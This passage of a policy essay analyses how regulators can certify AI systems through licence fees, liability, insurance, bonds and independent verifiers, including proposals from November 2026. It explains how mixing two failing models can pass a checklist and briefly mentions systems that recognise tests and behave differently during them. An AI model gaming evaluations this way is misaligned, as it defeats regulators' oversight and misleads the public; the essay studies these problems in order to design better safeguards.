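In the earlier example of the hard test, safe systems pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones pass 40% of the time after some gaming, so the fee must be between 40% and 90% of the cap on earnings. This is the same range that worked for the narrow permit. If a developer stands to earn $1 billion, the fee must be at least $400 million. A fee of $1 million would be enough only if at most one in a thousand unsafe systems passed the test. The regulator could instead lower the cap, but this would also reduce what developers of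 safe systems can earn.

Singh and colleagues note that the scheme can also use penalties. The provider then starts with a credit, and the evidence determines how much it must pay, up to a maximum. Perfect sorting is therefore still possible in theory when payments are limited, but a low limit requires a very accurate test.

### How two failing models can pass

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu meeting both conditions exists exactly when the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. The set is convex if any random mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant, and closed if it includes its own boundary. For example, the set is closed if the rule requires accuracy above 90%, because a model at exactly 90% fails, but not if the rule requires accuracy of at least 90%, because that model passes.

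Convexity is necessary because a provider can mix models. Suppose a checklist requires a system to score above 80% both at refusing dangerous requests and at answering harmless ones. Model A scores 95% on refusals and 70% on harmless requests, and model B scores the reverse, so both fail. If the provider sends each request to A or B with equal probability, the combined system scores 82.5% on both and passes.

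No menu of licences can let in the mixture and keep out both models. Under any licence, the mixture's expected earnings are the average of A's and B's. If neither A nor B can expect to earn more than the fee, neither can the mixture. So the regulator must either turn away a system that meets its checklist or let in one that doesn't.

The proof in the other direction is geometric. If the non-compliant set is closed and convex, one can draw a flat boundary between it and any given compliant distribution. The regulator can rescale that boundary into a licence in which all payments lie between zero and *R* and a distribution on the boundary earns *C* on average.

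A checklist usually violates the condition, because a system that fails any item fails the whole list. The non-compliant set is then the union of the sets that fail each item, and a mixture of points from different sets can fall outside all of them. So the whole list may be unenforceable even when each item is enforceable on its own.

In a simulation, Singh and colleagues prohibited three evidence distributions and let a provider mix them equally. When the regulator compared the evidence with each prohibited distribution separately, it gave the provider a profitable licence, because the mixture matched none of them. Prohibiting every mixture of the three as well prevented this.

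Prohibiting all mixtures keeps out some honest developers. A single model that scores 88% in both areas meets the checklist, but it produces the same evidence as an even mixture of two failing models, one scoring 100% and 76% and the other 76% and 100%. The regulator can't distinguish the two by their answers, so it must exclude both. Only a system whose shortfalls from 100% add up to less than 20 points can enter. That means an average above 90% with two areas and above 98% with ten, although the checklist requires only 80% in each.

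Singh and colleagues also suggest replacing the checklist with a weighted average, which satisfies the condition. But a high score in one area can then make up for a low score in another. If the regulator required an average above 82%, models A and B would both pass, even though each scored 70% in one area.

Whether mixing counts as gaming depends on the purpose of the rule. If the regulator cares only about average performance in each area, the combined system is better than A or B alone. If the regulator wants every answer to come from a model that meets the standard, it has to examine the models inside the system.

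The theorem also assumes that providers know their own evidence distribution and act on expected profit. It further assumes that the model behaves the same way when the regulator collects evidence as it does in use, which is false if the system recognises tests and behaves differently during them.

### Liability, insurance and bonds

Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation, but he argues that liability is not enough on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him and agrees with both points.

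Liability falls short partly because a company can't pay more than it has, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, and the developer has assets of $10 billion. A safety measure that costs $300 million would reduce the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. This is worth $1 billion to society, but only $100 million to the developer, because the accident can't cost it more than $10 billion. The developer therefore won't take the measure, even if courts work perfectly.

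Compulsory insurance can raise the limit. If the developer must carry $40 billion of cover and the premium reflects the risk, taking the measure lowers the premium by $400 million, which makes it worthwhile. But the insurer has to know whether the developer has taken the measure, so it faces the same hidden-information problem as a certifier. Unlike a certifier in the earlier sections, it can charge developers different prices.

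Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding these risks from their policies. They also want governments that buy AI systems to require frontier developers to have explicit insurance cover.

A bond is money that the developer deposits before release and loses if the certifier finds a serious violation. This solves the problems of delay and bankruptcy, because the certifier already holds the money. Suppose the bond is $500 million and the certifier is right as often as in the first example. A developer with an unsafe system expects to lose $300 million and one with a safe system $25 million, plus the cost of tying up the money. A small company might be unable to raise the deposit, and would then need an insurer or bank to guarantee the bond.

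Neither insurance nor bonds can cover harm that exceeds what any firm or insurer can pay, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to collect the money. A regulator can partly avoid this limit by fining carelessness before it causes harm. In the example, if inspectors would catch a developer that skipped the $300 million measure half the time, a fine of more than $600 million would make the measure worth taking. The developer could pay that fine out of its assets, but if its annual turnover were also $10 billion, the EU's ceiling would limit the fine to half the necessary amount.

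### When developers pay their certifiers

Some payments in AI regulation weaken incentives. Several US proposals would let the government set safety goals and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to certify that developers meet those goals. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay these organisations, giving them a financial reason to be lenient.

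Supporters of private verifiers argue that they understand the technology better than legislators or agencies do and can update standards faster. Gillian Hadfield has developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball has argued for a version modelled on bank supervision. Supporters also expect competition to keep verifiers honest.

Competition does this only if a lenient verifier has enough to lose. Suppose each client pays a verifier $5 million a year. If the verifier fails a client's unsafe system, it loses that client. If it passes the system, there is a 10% chance that somebody finds out and the verifier loses all its clients. With four clients, passing the system costs the verifier $2 million on average, while failing it costs $5 million. Failing it is cheaper only if the verifier has more than ten clients, and there may not be that many frontier developers.

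Lawmakers have started to act on the idea. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed verifiers. California's SB 813, which failed, would have protected developers from liability claims if they met a private organisation's standards. Such protection would make a lenient certificate even more valuable to developers, because it would remove a penalty as well as grant approval.

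Connecticut has gone furthest, with a law adopted in spring 2026 that creates a pilot in which the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers. Certification will help companies in court without shielding them completely. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the model, calls the framework voluntary and says the state will set the safety standards. The Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the bill (2026) describes the purpose as ensuring compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, and says a research institute must evaluate the programme. The pilot starts on 1 July 2027, according to the auditing firm BABL AI, so it can't yet show whether verifiers are lenient with the companies that pay them.

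Pollution control offers better evidence. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others re-check some of their readings. Auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. Chimney emissions are easier to re-measure than the safety of an AI system, so re-checks might work less well for AI. But assigning certifiers at random and paying them from a common fund doesn't depend on easy measurement.

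The Institute for Law and AI prefers compulsory liability insurance because an insurer, unlike a verifier paid by the developer, loses its own money if it misjudges a risk, and so has a reason to be careful. But the insurer has no reason to care about harm above its policy limit, and it would still compete for customers.

Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but make them more independent. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and people to wait before moving between auditing and the companies they audited. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. A non-profit body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. In the example with four clients, honesty would cost a verifier less than leniency if closer supervision raised the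 chance of catching a lenient verifier from 10% to more than 25%.

### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined possible US legislation for frontier AI. Three of its five principles bear directly on certification. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they started training it or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would have to test frontier models. Companies would also have to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. (The other two principles concern the speed of AI development.)

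The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other risks to national security, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The government could block the public release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but it would have to follow a defined procedure to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions.

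Embedded evaluators could make fines more effective by raising the chance of detection. If gaming gains a developer €150 million and the fine is €300 million, the fine deters only if detection is more likely than not. A regulator that can't raise the fine can still make detection that likely by placing evaluators inside the company. If developers chose and paid the licensed testers, however, the testers would have the conflict of interest that the Institute for Law and AI describes.

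In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports all three requirements and the power to block models, but expects disputes over how to use that power because the science of assessing AI risk is still too weak to settle them. Blocking a model would be a much heavier penalty than any current fine, but the threat will deter a developer less if it expects the government to lose those disputes.

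David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but the many companies with small custom models cannot. In September, Sacks had told CBS News that fears about AI were becoming a panic, and the network summed up the position in the headline *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

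Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more on small companies. An evaluation that costs $10 million takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. But Amodei's testing requirement is for frontier models, and a law could exempt small companies, as California does with its penalties. An exemption could leave out models that worry safety advocates, though. VandeHei and Allen note that these include small models, especially ones that users can download and strip of safeguards.

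Anthropic could benefit from rules that burden its rivals more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is ahead in the race it wants to slow and was preparing to go public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic's support is therefore weak evidence that the rules are good for the public, but it isn't evidence that they are bad, since the same rules would let the government block Anthropic's own models.

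The United States has not enacted any of this. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but Amodei argues that only a legal mandate can make every company comply, and that a single defector could put the public at risk. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any regulation they pass. For now, a US certifier would have to work largely without fines big enough to matter to a large developer, while a European one can impose such fines if it detects enough of the gaming.
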